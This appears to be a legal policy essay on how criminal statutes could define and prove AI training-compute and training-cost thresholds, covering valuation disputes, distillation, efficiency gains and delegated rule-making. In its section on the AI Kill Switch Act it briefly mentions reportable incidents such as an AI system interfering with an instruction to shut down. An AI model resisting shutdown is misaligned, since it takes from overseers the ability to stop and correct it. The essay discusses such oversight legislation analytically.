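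Chips could also count their own operations. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for this, but engineers designed them to find faults, and someone who controls the chip's built-in software may be able to alter the results. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, then another four years to spread widely enough. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports in *Verification of Frontier AI* that experts disagree about whether hardware checks robust enough for rival states are possible. The most optimistic experts expected large-scale production within two years.

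The best evidence in a domestic prosecution today would be the company's logs, checked against cloud records and explained by an engineer who worked on the run. The measurement method would not need to withstand a hostile government. If the logs, cloud records and testimony agreed on a total of 2 × 10^26, they could well satisfy the criminal standard of proof. They could also do so at 1.1 × 10^26 if the records were unusually complete, but even good records may leave a reasonable doubt at 1.02 × 10^26. None of the auditing methods can yet prove such totals without the developer's records.

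### Keeping the records

A legislature that makes compute an offence element should therefore require developers to keep the evidence. The EU's AI Act requires providers to document the compute, training time and energy used for a general-purpose model, but an expert can't recalculate the total from a summary. California's SB 53 follows an approach that *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes as trusting companies to manage risks while giving the government ways to check their claims, but it doesn't prescribe the training logs that a prosecution would need.

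For each stage of training, developers should record the number and type of chips, the number format, the utilisation, the productive time, the tokens processed and the active parameters. They should also keep selected checkpoints and the code needed to repeat some steps. They should keep the records for at least five years after the model's most recent training, to match the time limit on federal prosecutions.

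A developer could send a cryptographic hash of its logs to an outside body every day so that later changes to the logs could be detected. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and altering the file changes the code. The outside body would not see the logs, but investigators could later check them against the hashes. The developer could still falsify entries as it made them, so the cloud provider or power company should keep its own records too.

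The duty to keep records could apply to anyone who trains AI on a cluster above a certain speed, which investigators can calculate from the number and type of chips. It should not depend on the total that prosecutors are trying to prove. Executive Order 14110 required companies to report clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second, but the 30,000 H100s in the example reach only about 3 × 10^19 with 16-bit numbers. A limit of 10^19 would cover them. A cluster just below that limit, running at 40 per cent utilisation, would need more than nine months to perform 10^26 operations, while leading developers usually finish a training run in two to four months.

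## Training cost as an alternative to operations

Some laws and bills measure a training run by the cost of its computing, either instead of or in addition to the number of operations. A high cost threshold exempts small developers. Supporters of California's vetoed SB 1047 assured start-ups on a campaign page, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, that the bill covered only models costing more than $100 million.

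A cost threshold also takes more operations to reach as computing gets cheaper, without any amendment to the law. If the rent for a chip falls from $4 an hour to $2, $100 million buys twice as many operations, so a run must be twice as large before the law covers it. This would limit the growth in covered developers that David Sacks complains of. But as algorithms improve, dangerous models could become cheaper to train while the law covers only larger runs.

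### The AI Kill Switch Act

US Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) in July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The bill covers AI systems whose computing would cost more than $100 million at the "prevailing market price of cloud computing" in the United States, as determined by the Secretary of Homeland Security. If a company offers such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year, it must be able to shut the system down. It must also report certain incidents within 15 days, such as the system interfering with an instruction to shut down. After an incident, the Secretary can order the company to restrict the system or turn it off.

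The penalties are civil. After a hearing, the Secretary can impose up to $2 million a day for a violation, or $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order. A company that corrects a minor violation within 30 days of discovering it has not violated the act. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill was still in committee in late November, and that Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

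If Congress instead made it a crime to operate a covered system without a working shutdown mechanism, prosecutors would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the computing used to train the system would have cost more than $100 million. The defence could dispute the price as well as the amount of computing.

### Cost figures in California and New York

SB 1047, formally the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Developers would have assessed the cost themselves, using average cloud prices at the start of training. The dollar figure would have risen with inflation. According to the legal blog Inside Global Tech, a state agency could have changed the number of operations but not the dollar figure.

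For some violations, the bill would also have let a court impose a civil penalty of up to 10 per cent of the market cost of the model's training compute, and up to 30 per cent for later violations. If a criminal statute set its maximum fine that way, a jury would have to find the cost even if the offence mentioned only operations. In *Southern Union Co. v. United States* (2012), a gas company had illegally stored mercury, an offence with a maximum fine of $50,000 a day. The U.S. Supreme Court held, six to three, that the jury had to find any fact that increased the maximum fine, such as the number of days the violation lasted.

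New York's original RAISE Act used the same two figures to define a frontier model, with a separate $5 million figure for distilled models. It applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training compute for frontier models. The cost covered only the final training run, calculated at average published US cloud prices when training began, according to AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025).

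When Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, lawmakers had already agreed to replace its cost thresholds with a $500 million revenue test, as National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) explains. She signed the amendments in March 2026. They keep the figure of 10^26 operations and take effect on 1 January 2027, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). California's SB 53 has no compute-cost figure either.

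### One training run at five prices

Suppose a company trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations on Nvidia H100 chips, each performing 400 trillion operations a second. The run takes:

5 × 10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 3,600) ≈ 34.7 million chip-hours

The cost depends on which rental price the court uses. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) gives hourly prices from $1.38 on small clouds and marketplaces to $12.29 at the largest cloud companies, and puts Google's list price at about $11.06. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares two mid-October figures, an index of transactions at specialist AI clouds and the median of 36 advertised prices.

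| Price measure | Price per chip-hour | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest price, July 2026 | $1.38 | $48 million |
| Transaction index, October 2026 | $2.74 | $95 million |
| Advertised median, October 2026 | $3.53 | $123 million |
| Google list price, July 2026 | $11.06 | $384 million |
| Highest price, July 2026 | $12.29 | $427 million |

The two October measures put the same run on opposite sides of $100 million, although both may be correct. The highest price in the table is about nine times the lowest. By comparison, the range of utilisation that Meta reported for Llama 3 would change the total number of operations by only about 13 per cent.

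The court could take a single price from a published index. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes an hourly weighted average of prices from large clouds, specialist clouds and marketplaces, combined with surveys of contract prices. But the index price depends on how the compilers weight those sources, and a defence expert could justify different weights.

The cost also depends on the chip. If a newer chip works twice as fast for one and a half times the rent, the same number of operations costs a quarter less. At the advertised median, the cost in the example would fall from $123 million to $92 million. The AI Kill Switch Act doesn't specify whether to price the chips the company used or the cheapest way to buy the same computing.

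### Market price or price paid

The AI Kill Switch Act refers to what the computing "would" cost, so it apparently uses the market price even if the company paid less. The FRONTIER Act instead uses amounts "paid or incurred" on AI development to determine which developers are large enough for its stricter duties.

If a company rents its chips, prosecutors could more easily prove the price it paid, because they could add up its invoices. But that price would depend on the company's bargaining power. A large customer that negotiated a rent of $1.90 would pay $66 million for the run in the example, while a start-up paying the advertised median would pay $123 million. If the offence began at $100 million, only the start-up would be guilty, although both models used the same training compute.

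A company that owns its chips has no rental invoice, so an accountant has to spread the purchase price over the chips' working life. Suppose each chip, with its share of the building and other equipment, cost $40,000. Over four years of constant use, that is $1.14 an hour per chip, or about $40 million for the run before electricity and staff. Over two years, it is about $79 million. An accountant could defend either period, since a chip may still work long after newer models have made it uncompetitive.

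The FRONTIER Act avoids this calculation by counting spending regardless of how a company's accounts treat it. A company that bought $1 billion of chips for AI training could therefore have to count the whole sum at once. This is a reasonable way to measure a company's size over three years, but it wouldn't show what one model cost.

Prices within a corporate group are easy to manipulate. If a cloud company charged its own AI subsidiary $1 an hour, the subsidiary would pay only $35 million for the run. US tax law lets the tax authorities adjust prices between related companies to what independent companies would have agreed. A compute offence based on the price paid would need a similar rule, which would bring back the dispute over market prices.

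### The valuation date

SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act calculated training cost using prices at the start of training. The AI Kill Switch Act doesn't specify a date for the "prevailing" price, so it could mean the price during training, when the company failed to maintain a shutdown mechanism, or when the Secretary made the determination.

The date used to price a training run can decide the case, because chip rental prices can rise. GetDeploying, a website that tracks cloud listings, put the median advertised H100 price at $3.00 an hour in August 2025 and $3.38 a year later. A run of 4.5 × 10^25 operations would have cost about $94 million at the earlier price and $106 million at the later one. If the statute used the later date, a developer could cross a $100 million threshold after training had ended.

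For a criminal offence, it is better to calculate training cost using compute prices at the start of training, because the developer can still change its plans then. But if a company keeps updating a model for years, the statute must also specify whether to price each update separately. SB 1047 calculated the cost of fine-tuning using prices at the start of fine-tuning.

### Staff, data and experiments

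Training cost could include more than the cost of chips. Researchers' salaries and licences for books can be expensive, but neither adds to the number of operations. The FRONTIER Act probably includes both, since it counts all spending attributable to AI development. The AI Kill Switch Act counts only computing power, but it refers to the power used when a system was "developed", which may cover experiments as well as the final run. If a company spent $60 million on the final run and $70 million on experiments for the same system, whether the system was covered could depend on how "developed" is interpreted. The original RAISE Act clearly excluded the experiments.

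*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* proposes counting technical costs throughout a project, except staff and hardware purchases. It criticises the widely quoted $6 million budget for DeepSeek-V3 because it excludes the cost of training another model whose outputs helped to train DeepSeek-V3. Prosecutors could not safely rely on a published budget without finding out which costs the developer had included.

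The same paper recommends separate cost and compute thresholds, either of which would trigger regulation. A developer that bought expensive human-written data to reduce its compute might still exceed the cost threshold. SB 1047 required both thresholds to be met. In a criminal offence, requiring both would protect more defendants but give prosecutors another element to prove. At 400 trillion operations a second per chip, a run just above 10^26 operations costs $96 million at the lowest price in the table and $190 million at the transaction index, so the defence could dispute the cost only if the chips were unusually cheap. It could do so more often as prices fell.

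### How courts value stolen goods

Theft law has long made the seriousness of a crime depend on market value. In *People v. Tijerina* (1969), the California Supreme Court held that a shop's price was enough to prove the value of stolen goods unless evidence showed that it did not reflect the retail market. Prosecutors could similarly prove training cost with the price list of the cloud company that the defendant rented from. The defence would offer evidence that large customers rarely pay list price.

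New York's theft law values stolen property at its market value at the time and place of the crime, or at its replacement cost if the market value is unclear. If neither can be established, the law treats the property as worth less than $250, which usually keeps the offence at its lowest level. A compute statute could similarly require acquittal if the evidence did not establish a price that put the run above $100 million.

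By contrast, the federal statute on stealing government property uses face value, market value or cost price, wholesale or retail, whichever is greatest. In the example, this rule could support a price of $12.29 an hour and a total of $427 million. A high valuation is easier to justify for a thief, who has committed a crime whatever the property is worth, than for the developer, who may have committed no crime if the correct price is $2.74 an hour.

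Courts have also had to value computer time. In *Lund v. Commonwealth* (1977), Charles Lund, a graduate student, had used a Virginia university's computer without permission. A witness valued the unauthorised use at up to $26,384, far above the $100 needed for grand larceny. The Virginia Supreme Court reversed his conviction because the larceny statute did not cover the use of a computer. It also held that the cost of the labour and computing that went into his printouts was not a proper measure of their value. The legislature made computer time a form of property the next year. An AI statute could avoid the problem of valuing the output by using the cost of computing directly, but it would still have to define that cost.

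### Whether an official can set the price

Suppose that before training starts, the Secretary publishes a rule valuing an H100 chip-hour at $3. A judge could tell jurors to apply that price as a matter of law, and they would decide how many chip-hours the company used. If they found 34.7 million, the cost would be $104 million. The wartime price ceilings in *Yakus* worked in much the same way, since the jury decided what the dealer had charged and did not reconsider the ceiling.

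If the Secretary instead investigates the company after training and finds that its run cost $123 million, that finding should not bind the jury. In *United States v. Gaudin* (1995), the judge in a trial for false statements on federal loan documents told the jury that the statements were material, meaning capable of influencing the agency. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the jury had to decide materiality because it was an element of the offence. A training cost above $100 million would also be an element.

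Prosecutors may not be able to show jurors the Secretary's finding. Federal Rule of Evidence 803(8) allows findings from official investigations in civil cases, and against the government in criminal cases, but not against a criminal defendant. Rule 803(17) allows market price lists that people in a trade generally rely on, so prosecutors could introduce a respected rental index, but jurors could still reject it.

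In the AI Kill Switch Act, "as determined by the Secretary" could apply only to the market price or to the whole question of whether a system's cost exceeds $100 million. In a criminal statute, a court would probably prefer the first reading, because the second would let an official decide an element of the offence. A price announced after training would still be unfair, even if it applied to every company.

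The bill also requires the Secretary to update the definition of covered technology every year, using listed factors and any others the Secretary considers relevant. *Touby* supports giving officials some power to define crimes, but the Court left open whether Congress must give more specific guidance in criminal cases. Letting officials set chip prices by a stated formula would be legally safer than letting them redefine which systems are covered.

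SB 1047 let the developer calculate the cost, provided that its assessment was reasonable. In criminal law, this rule would make prosecutions almost impossible when the cost was near the threshold. A company that used the $2.74 transaction index to calculate a cost of $95 million could argue that its assessment was reasonable, even if jurors preferred a higher price.

### Ease of proof and fair notice

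Cost could be easier to prove than operations if the price of chip time were fixed in advance. A prosecutor might be able to show from cloud bills and scheduler logs that a company used 50 million H100 chip-hours to train a model. At an official price of $3 per chip-hour, the training cost would be $150 million, and nobody would have to estimate utilisation. The statute would have to make clear that the price applied to chip time, not to the operations performed. Official prices would also be needed for other chips, including any that their owners never rent out.

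Without a fixed price, the number of operations is easier to prove than the cost of training. Both require evidence of how much work the chips did or how long they ran, but cost also raises a dispute over market prices that even perfect training logs can't settle. Invoices could prove cost quite easily if the offence were based on the price paid and the company rented all its chips from an independent supplier. But leading developers often own chips or use those of related companies, so this exception would leave out many of the most important cases.

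A threshold in operations also gives developers better notice, because their engineers can track the total without knowing what anyone else pays for computing. In *International Harvester Co. v. Kentucky* (1914), the Supreme Court overturned a company's conviction under state laws that prohibited combinations from raising prices above "real value", which Kentucky's courts defined as the market value under fair competition and normal conditions. Justice Holmes objected that businesses would have to guess what their goods would sell for in an imaginary market. A cost threshold is less vague than Kentucky's standard because cloud prices are real, but a developer still couldn't know which of several prices a jury would choose.

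A legislature that wants a cost threshold in a criminal offence should publish a price for each type of chip before a training run begins and keep that price fixed until the run ends. Otherwise, it should set the threshold in operations.

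## Building dangerous models below the threshold

A developer can build a powerful model below a compute threshold without miscounting or hiding any operations. Suppose unlicensed training above 10^26 operations is a crime, and a company uses 3 × 10^25 to build a model as capable as one that took 10^26 two years earlier. The company has not committed the crime, but if legislators chose 10^26 because they feared what such models could do, the offence no longer covers everything they were worried about.

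American law generally treats staying below a limit as compliance. In *Bullen v. Wisconsin* (1916), Justice Holmes wrote that people on the safe side of a legal line are no worse off for having gone as close to it as the law permits. Tax law qualifies this principle. In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), the Supreme Court accepted that people may arrange their affairs to pay less tax, but it disregarded a corporate reorganisation that had no business purpose. AI developers usually have a business purpose for using less compute, because it saves money.

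A threshold can also change what developers build. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn warn in *Beyond FLOPs* that some companies may stop training at the limit and release models that are more error-prone than they would have been with further training.

### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). Strictly speaking, the student learns from the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible next token, but many people also use "distillation" for training on text the teacher writes. Epoch AI identifies three uses of compute: training the student, training the teacher, and generating the teacher's outputs. Existing rules typically count only the first.

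Suppose a licensed laboratory trains a teacher model with 1 trillion parameters on 50 trillion tokens. It then runs the teacher on 10 trillion tokens and gives the outputs to an unlicensed company, which uses them to train a student model with 200 billion parameters.

| Source of compute | Operations |
|---|---|
| Student's training | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| Teacher's outputs | 2 × 10^25 |
| Teacher's training | 3 × 10^26 |

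The student exceeds 10^26 operations only if the statute counts the teacher's training. Counting the compute used to generate the teacher's outputs makes even less difference when the student is trained on written text. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The teacher in the example could generate that many tokens with 8 × 10^21 operations.

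Researchers disagree about how much compute distillation saves. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that it reduces the compute needed by up to about tenfold, based partly on the relative sizes of teacher and student models. In one experiment they describe, the saving was smaller, and the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60 per cent less compute. Epoch AI concludes from newer evidence that distillation probably reduces compute several-fold, but not tenfold, across a broad range of abilities. It can save much more on a narrow skill such as mathematics.

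A developer also can't shrink a student model indefinitely and expect it to keep all of its teacher's abilities. DeepSeek-R1 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and scored 71.5 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. A student with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1 per cent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8 per cent. Even so, a several-fold reduction in training compute is enough to bring a model that would otherwise need 3 × 10^26 operations below 10^26.

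### Three rules for distilled models

The simplest rule counts only the student's compute, which the developer can measure and prosecutors can prove from the developer's records. In the example, however, that compute is about an eighth of the threshold, even if the student is nearly as capable as its teacher.

This rule works better if one company trains both models. Pistillo and Villalobos worry about a developer that trains an "incognito" teacher above the threshold, never releases it, and sells only the student. If the offence is unlicensed training, the company commits it by training the teacher, even without releasing it, though investigators would still have to discover that the teacher existed. The gap is larger when someone else trained the teacher lawfully, for example under a licence, abroad, or before the offence took effect.

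Adding the teacher's compute to the student's total would close that gap, but it would cover far too many models. A hobbyist who trained a tiny model on a thousand answers from the teacher would have a total above 3 × 10^26. The 1.5-billion-parameter student of DeepSeek-R1 would count as having used at least as much compute as R1, despite scoring less than half as much on the science test. Developers often couldn't calculate their totals, because the leading laboratories rarely publish how much compute they use for training. Anyone who trains on text from the internet will also include some that AI models wrote.

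New York tried to cover distilled models separately. The original text of the RAISE Act, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), defined frontier models to include any model distilled from one above the main thresholds, if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. At the $2.74 rental price and chip speed used in the earlier cost example, $5 million buys about 2.6 × 10^24 operations. The student model here would cost about $23 million, so the clause would probably cover it, while the hobbyist's model would be exempt.

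The clause suited a civil law better than it would suit a criminal one. It defined distillation as using a larger model to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities". A jury would have to decide whether 62.1 per cent was similar to 71.5 per cent, and on which tests the two models had to be similar. The definition also covered only "supervised learning", in which a model learns from examples of correct answers. A defendant who had used the larger model to grade the smaller one's answers during reinforcement learning could argue that the definition did not cover this. The clause also did not cover a model distilled from another distilled model that fell below the main thresholds, because the larger model had to meet those thresholds itself.

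The amendments to New York's law remove the clause on distilled models, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* confirms. The amending bill, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, defines a frontier model by the number of operations alone. Once the amendments take effect, a distilled model will count as a frontier model in New York only if it exceeds the ordinary threshold of 10^26 operations.

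A criminal statute could use a simpler version of the clause. It could prohibit unlicensed training with more than 10^25 operations if the developer trained the model substantially on the outputs of a model trained with more than 10^26. The offence would then not depend on the price of chips or a comparison of capabilities. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest the same 10^25 figure for models that reuse others, based on their tenfold estimate. If Epoch AI's lower estimate is right, 10^25 would also cover some student models that are weaker than a model trained with 10^26 operations.

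### Proving which model was the teacher

Under any rule that depends on the teacher model, prosecutors must identify that model. If one company trained both models, its training code and data files should show where the student's examples came from. If the teacher belongs to another company, prosecutors will probably need that company's help.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) illustrates the evidence such a company might have. Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It linked the accounts to the laboratories through internet addresses, shared payment methods, coordinated timing and request metadata, the technical information attached to each query. In DeepSeek's case, it traced accounts to particular researchers.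 MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

This would be good evidence of who asked the questions, though a defendant could point out that some of the traffic went through resellers who mixed it with requests from unrelated customers. It would be weaker evidence of what the laboratory did with the answers, because it might collect millions of them and use them only to evaluate its own models, or discard most of them. Prosecutors would need the student model's training data, or a witness who had worked with it. A resemblance between the two models' writing wouldn't be enough, because the student could have learned the teacher's habits from text on the public internet.

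Prosecutors would also have to prove that the teacher model's training compute exceeded 10^26 operations. The teacher's developer might be willing to testify as the victim, but it would have to disclose its training records and let the defence challenge them. The trial could then involve disputes over the training compute of both models.

### Algorithmic efficiency

Developers can also use less compute by finding better training methods. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. In 2024 Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. A tenfold reduction would then take:

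8 × log₂ 10 ≈ 26.6 months

At that rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations by using 10^25 about 27 months later.

Newer estimates of annual algorithmic progress vary widely. At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates about 1.6-fold when the data and model size stay the same. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates 2.1-fold, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) infers about threefold from the falling cost of using open models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80 per cent interval of twofold to fiftyfold. At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at the model that reached each level of capability with the least compute.

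| Estimate | Yearly reduction in compute needed | Time for 10^25 to match 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6-fold | 59 months |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.1-fold | 37 months |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.8-fold | 27 months |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3-fold | 25 months |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 12 months |
| MIRI | 60-fold | 7 months |

The estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. Gundlach's estimate leaves out improvements in training data, which Epoch AI thinks may account for most of the progress. MIRI fitted trends at separate capability levels and chose subjectively how much weight to give each. Epoch AI warns that such trends often rest on only a handful of models. It also says none of the published estimates it reviewed fully captures gains from post-training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measured progress at fixed compute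 budgets instead, and its estimates of the yearly gain ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 units on its capability scale.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* raises a more basic objection. It attributes most past gains to two changes whose benefits grow with compute: the switch to the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and a better balance between model size and data. Nearly every developer has already made both changes. If the analysis is right, a threshold may become outdated more slowly than past averages suggest. But according to Epoch AI, the paper's experiments used at most 10^18 operations and its conclusions extend to 10^23, a thousandth of the threshold in question.

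Individual models show that the effect is real even if its speed is uncertain. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did much better on a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI calculates from this and similar models that the compute needed for the same performance fell two- to fivefold a year. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI also trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because it focused on post-training a smaller model.

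A fixed threshold will cover a shrinking share of the models that have a particular ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. This matters less if the offence is meant to control the most advanced models of the day rather than a particular ability. The threshold may keep covering those models, because the leading developers usually combine better methods with more compute.

### More compute when the model is used

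A developer can also improve a model's results by using more compute for inference, which means running the model after training. The model can reason for longer before answering, or it can produce many answers and software can pick the best. OpenAI's o1 scored 77 per cent on GPQA Diamond, compared with 48 per cent for GPT-4o. Epoch AI attributes the gain to longer reasoning and to extra training that probably took less than 10 per cent of GPT-4o's pre-training compute.

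Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal compute per request can replace a roughly 100-fold increase in training compute. For mathematics and programming, using 100,000 to 1 million times the normal amount can replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase. A model trained with 10^24 operations might therefore match one trained with 10^26 on some tasks.

The cost limits how often people will use much more compute to answer a question. If an ordinary answer costs one cent, an answer that takes 1,000 times as much compute costs about $10. That is too expensive for most chatbot conversations, but cheap for someone looking for a flaw in a bank's software.

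*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found in September that the thresholds in the EU's AI Act, the revoked American executive order and the UK's voluntary approach all leave out compute used for inference. The amended RAISE Act has the same gap because its compute total covers only the original training run and later modifications of the model.

Pistillo and Villalobos would convert unusually heavy inference into an equivalent amount of training compute and add it to the total. This would work badly in an offence of unlicensed training, because a company could finish a model at 10^24 operations and become guilty a year later when a customer ran it for longer than usual. The conversion rate also varies by task, so the same model could be above the threshold for programming and below it for translation. A legislature that wants to control heavy inference should regulate the people who run the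 model instead of adding inference to the training total.

Ansari assesses twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference. Fifteen build on technology already in commercial use, but none of the twenty is adequate against a government with advanced capabilities that runs the model itself. Cloud-based checks are also much less effective when people run published models on their own computers.

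### Lowering the figure

The most obvious response to more efficient training is to lower the threshold. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that a compute limit has to fall if developers can train catastrophically dangerous models below it. He thinks limits would probably become unworkable if a single consumer chip could train such a model, so his preferred system would also restrict some research on better training methods.

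American law already contains lower thresholds. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn describe Treasury Department rules on investment in Chinese AI that took effect in January 2025. The rules prohibit certain deals involving systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, or 10^24 for systems trained mainly on biological data, and require investors to report other deals involving systems above 10^23. Wilful violations are crimes under the emergency-powers statute that authorises the rules.

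Developers have fair notice of a lower threshold if the legislature publishes it in advance. But it would cover more harmless models, and small companies are less likely than large ones to have lawyers who follow changes to it.

If Congress lowered the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations, the ban on retroactive crimes would protect a company that had already finished training a model with 5 × 10^25. Congress could still require a licence for future use of the model. It would need to specify what happens if the company resumes training, because the model's total would already exceed the new threshold. The fairest rule would give the company time to apply for a licence before it resumes.

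### Letting an agency update the figure

Legislatures move slowly, so they may prefer to let an official change the threshold. The European Commission can amend the AI Act's figure to reflect better algorithms or more efficient hardware, and can also designate a model below the figure as posing systemic risk. New York's amended law gives officials less power over the threshold. A state office can make rules to implement the act, a power that DWT calls broad and contrasts with California's law. But the statute sets the figure at 10^26, and the office can only recommend changing it in its annual reports, which begin in 2028. California's technology department must review that state's definition by 1 January 2027.

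*Touby*, the case on temporary drug listings, is the main American authority on such powers in criminal law. Underground chemists had been slightly altering illegal drugs so that the new versions weren't on the official list. Congress responded by letting the Attorney General add a drug to the list for up to a year, with a possible six-month extension. Daniel and Lyrissa Touby were convicted of making a stimulant called Euphoria after the Drug Enforcement Administration temporarily listed it. They argued that Congress had unconstitutionally handed over its power to define crimes.

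The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law. The Attorney General had to find that listing the drug was necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to public safety, consider its history of abuse and its risk to public health, and publish notice at least 30 days in advance. The Court said these limits were specific enough even if the Constitution demands more guidance for criminal rules than for others. It also noted that defendants could challenge the listing at trial.

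Distillation raises a problem similar to the one in *Touby*, because people can produce something similar that falls outside the legal definition. A compute statute modelled on the law in that case could let an official lower the threshold to any figure between 10^25 and 10^26 after finding that models below the current one had specified dangerous abilities. The official would have to publish the evidence, and defendants could challenge the decision in court. Training runs take months to plan and complete, so 30 days' notice would be too short, and a new figure should apply only to runs that start after a longer notice period.

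A power to set the threshold at whatever level "public safety requires" would be riskier. In *Gundy v. United States* (2019), the Supreme Court narrowly upheld a law that let the Attorney General decide how sex-offender registration rules, which carry criminal penalties, applied to people convicted before the law passed. Three justices dissented, arguing that Congress had given away too much of its power. A compute statute would be easier to defend if it set a range for the threshold and required a finding.

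Congress could avoid delegation by writing a schedule of falling thresholds into the statute. A threshold that started at 10^26 operations in January 2027 and halved every eight months would reach 1.25 × 10^25 in January 2029. Developers would know every figure in advance. But if efficiency improved only 1.6-fold a year, a model with the original level of capability would need about 3.9 × 10^25 operations by then, so the threshold would also cover many weaker models. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, 10^24 operations would be enough, and the threshold would miss many models of that level. Estimates of efficiency growth are too far apart to justify fixing one rate in a criminal statute for years ahead.

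### Adding a capability element

A statute could also refer directly to what a model can do, for example by making capability an alternative to compute. A May 2024 draft of California's SB 1047, reproduced by Pistillo and Villalobos, would have covered models trained with enough compute that people could reasonably expect them to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The draft referred to "benchmarks commonly used" to measure performance. Legislators later removed this wording.

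The draft would have adjusted automatically to better algorithms and distillation, but as a criminal statute it would give poor notice of what is prohibited. Benchmarks become outdated, a model can do better on one and worse on another, and two models trained with 10^26 operations in 2024 could have performed very differently. Epoch AI also cautions that distilled models may be especially well adapted to particular tests, so one could match a 2024 model's scores without matching its general ability.

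The other option is to require both compute and capability. For instance, the offence could cover unlicensed training above 10^25 operations if the model passes a named test of its ability to help make biological weapons. A developer would not commit the offence if it stayed below 10^25 operations or if its model failed the test. The statute would have to fix, before training begins, the test, the passing score, and the tools and amount of inference that testers may use.

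Requiring both elements would make the lower threshold fairer, but prosecutors would have to prove an additional fact that is hard to measure. Developers also might not know whether a model would pass until they had trained it. To address this, the statute could criminalise keeping or using the model without a licence after it passes, instead of criminalising the training.

### Anti-circumvention clauses

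The Sanders-Casar bill's ban on attempts to "circumvent" its prohibitions could be read to cover distillation. A court would first have to decide whether a developer that stays below the threshold has circumvented anything. If the statute prohibits training above 10^25 operations and a developer finds a method that needs only 9 × 10^24, the developer has complied, even if it chose the method to stay below the threshold.

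Tax law has a general rule against avoidance, but the main consequence of breaking it is having to pay the tax. Under the American economic substance rule, a transaction must change the taxpayer's position in some meaningful way apart from its tax effects and have a substantial non-tax purpose. The usual penalty is 20 per cent of the underpaid tax, or 40 per cent if the taxpayer didn't disclose the relevant facts. Such an open-ended rule is harder to accept in a criminal offence, where a mistake can lead to years in prison rather than a financial loss.

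Drug law comes closer to a criminal precedent. The Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act of 1986 covers drugs intended for human consumption that are "substantially similar" in chemical structure to certain illegal drugs and have similar effects. Courts have generally rejected claims that the Act is too vague. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court said that requiring proof of the defendant's knowledge helps reduce concerns about vagueness.

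A legislature could likewise prohibit models "substantially similar" to one above the threshold. But similarity is harder to judge for models than for molecules, which chemists can compare atom by atom, because a student model may have a different structure from its teacher and share only some of its abilities. Distillation is also an ordinary commercial technique. Meta, for example, used its largest Llama 4 model to train the smaller ones. A vague clause could therefore deter many developers whose work isn't dangerous.

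A clause that names the technique would give better notice. The distillation offence suggested earlier would specify the kind of training it covers and how many operations developers may use. It would not cover methods that nobody has invented yet, but Congress or an official with a limited power like the one in *Touby* could add those for future training runs. The purpose-based structuring offence is enough for divided runs, since their combined compute would exceed the ordinary threshold.

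### Checking whether the figure still works

To find out whether 10^26 still separates more dangerous models from less dangerous ones, officials would need each model's training compute and its results on tests of the abilities that worried the legislature. They should use test questions that were not in the training data, and give every model the same tools and plenty of inference compute. They should include distilled models, because leaving them out would hide one of the main ways the threshold could fail.

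Suppose officials test 20 models on each side of the threshold when the law takes effect, and 18 of those above it and two of those below it can help a novice with a dangerous biological task. The threshold would then separate dangerous models from harmless ones well. If the numbers two years later were 19 above and 12 below, nearly all the tested models covered by the offence would still be dangerous, but it would miss more than a third of the dangerous models in the sample. If only five of the models above the threshold could help, the offence would mostly punish people for training harmless models.

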